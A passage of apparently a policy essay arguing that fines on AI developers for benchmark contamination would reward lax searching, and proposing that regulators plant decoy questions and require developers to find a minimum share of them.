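If skipping the search saved a developer $500,000 and the regulator inspected one release in five, the fine would have to exceed $2.5 million to deter this. Illinois's law caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. Fining developers for the contamination they find would also give them a reason to search badly. The regulator should instead require developers to find a minimum share of the decoys, and fine them for falling short or for hiding data. A developer that searches well and reports many copies would pay no fine, and the affected questions would be removed from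 its score.
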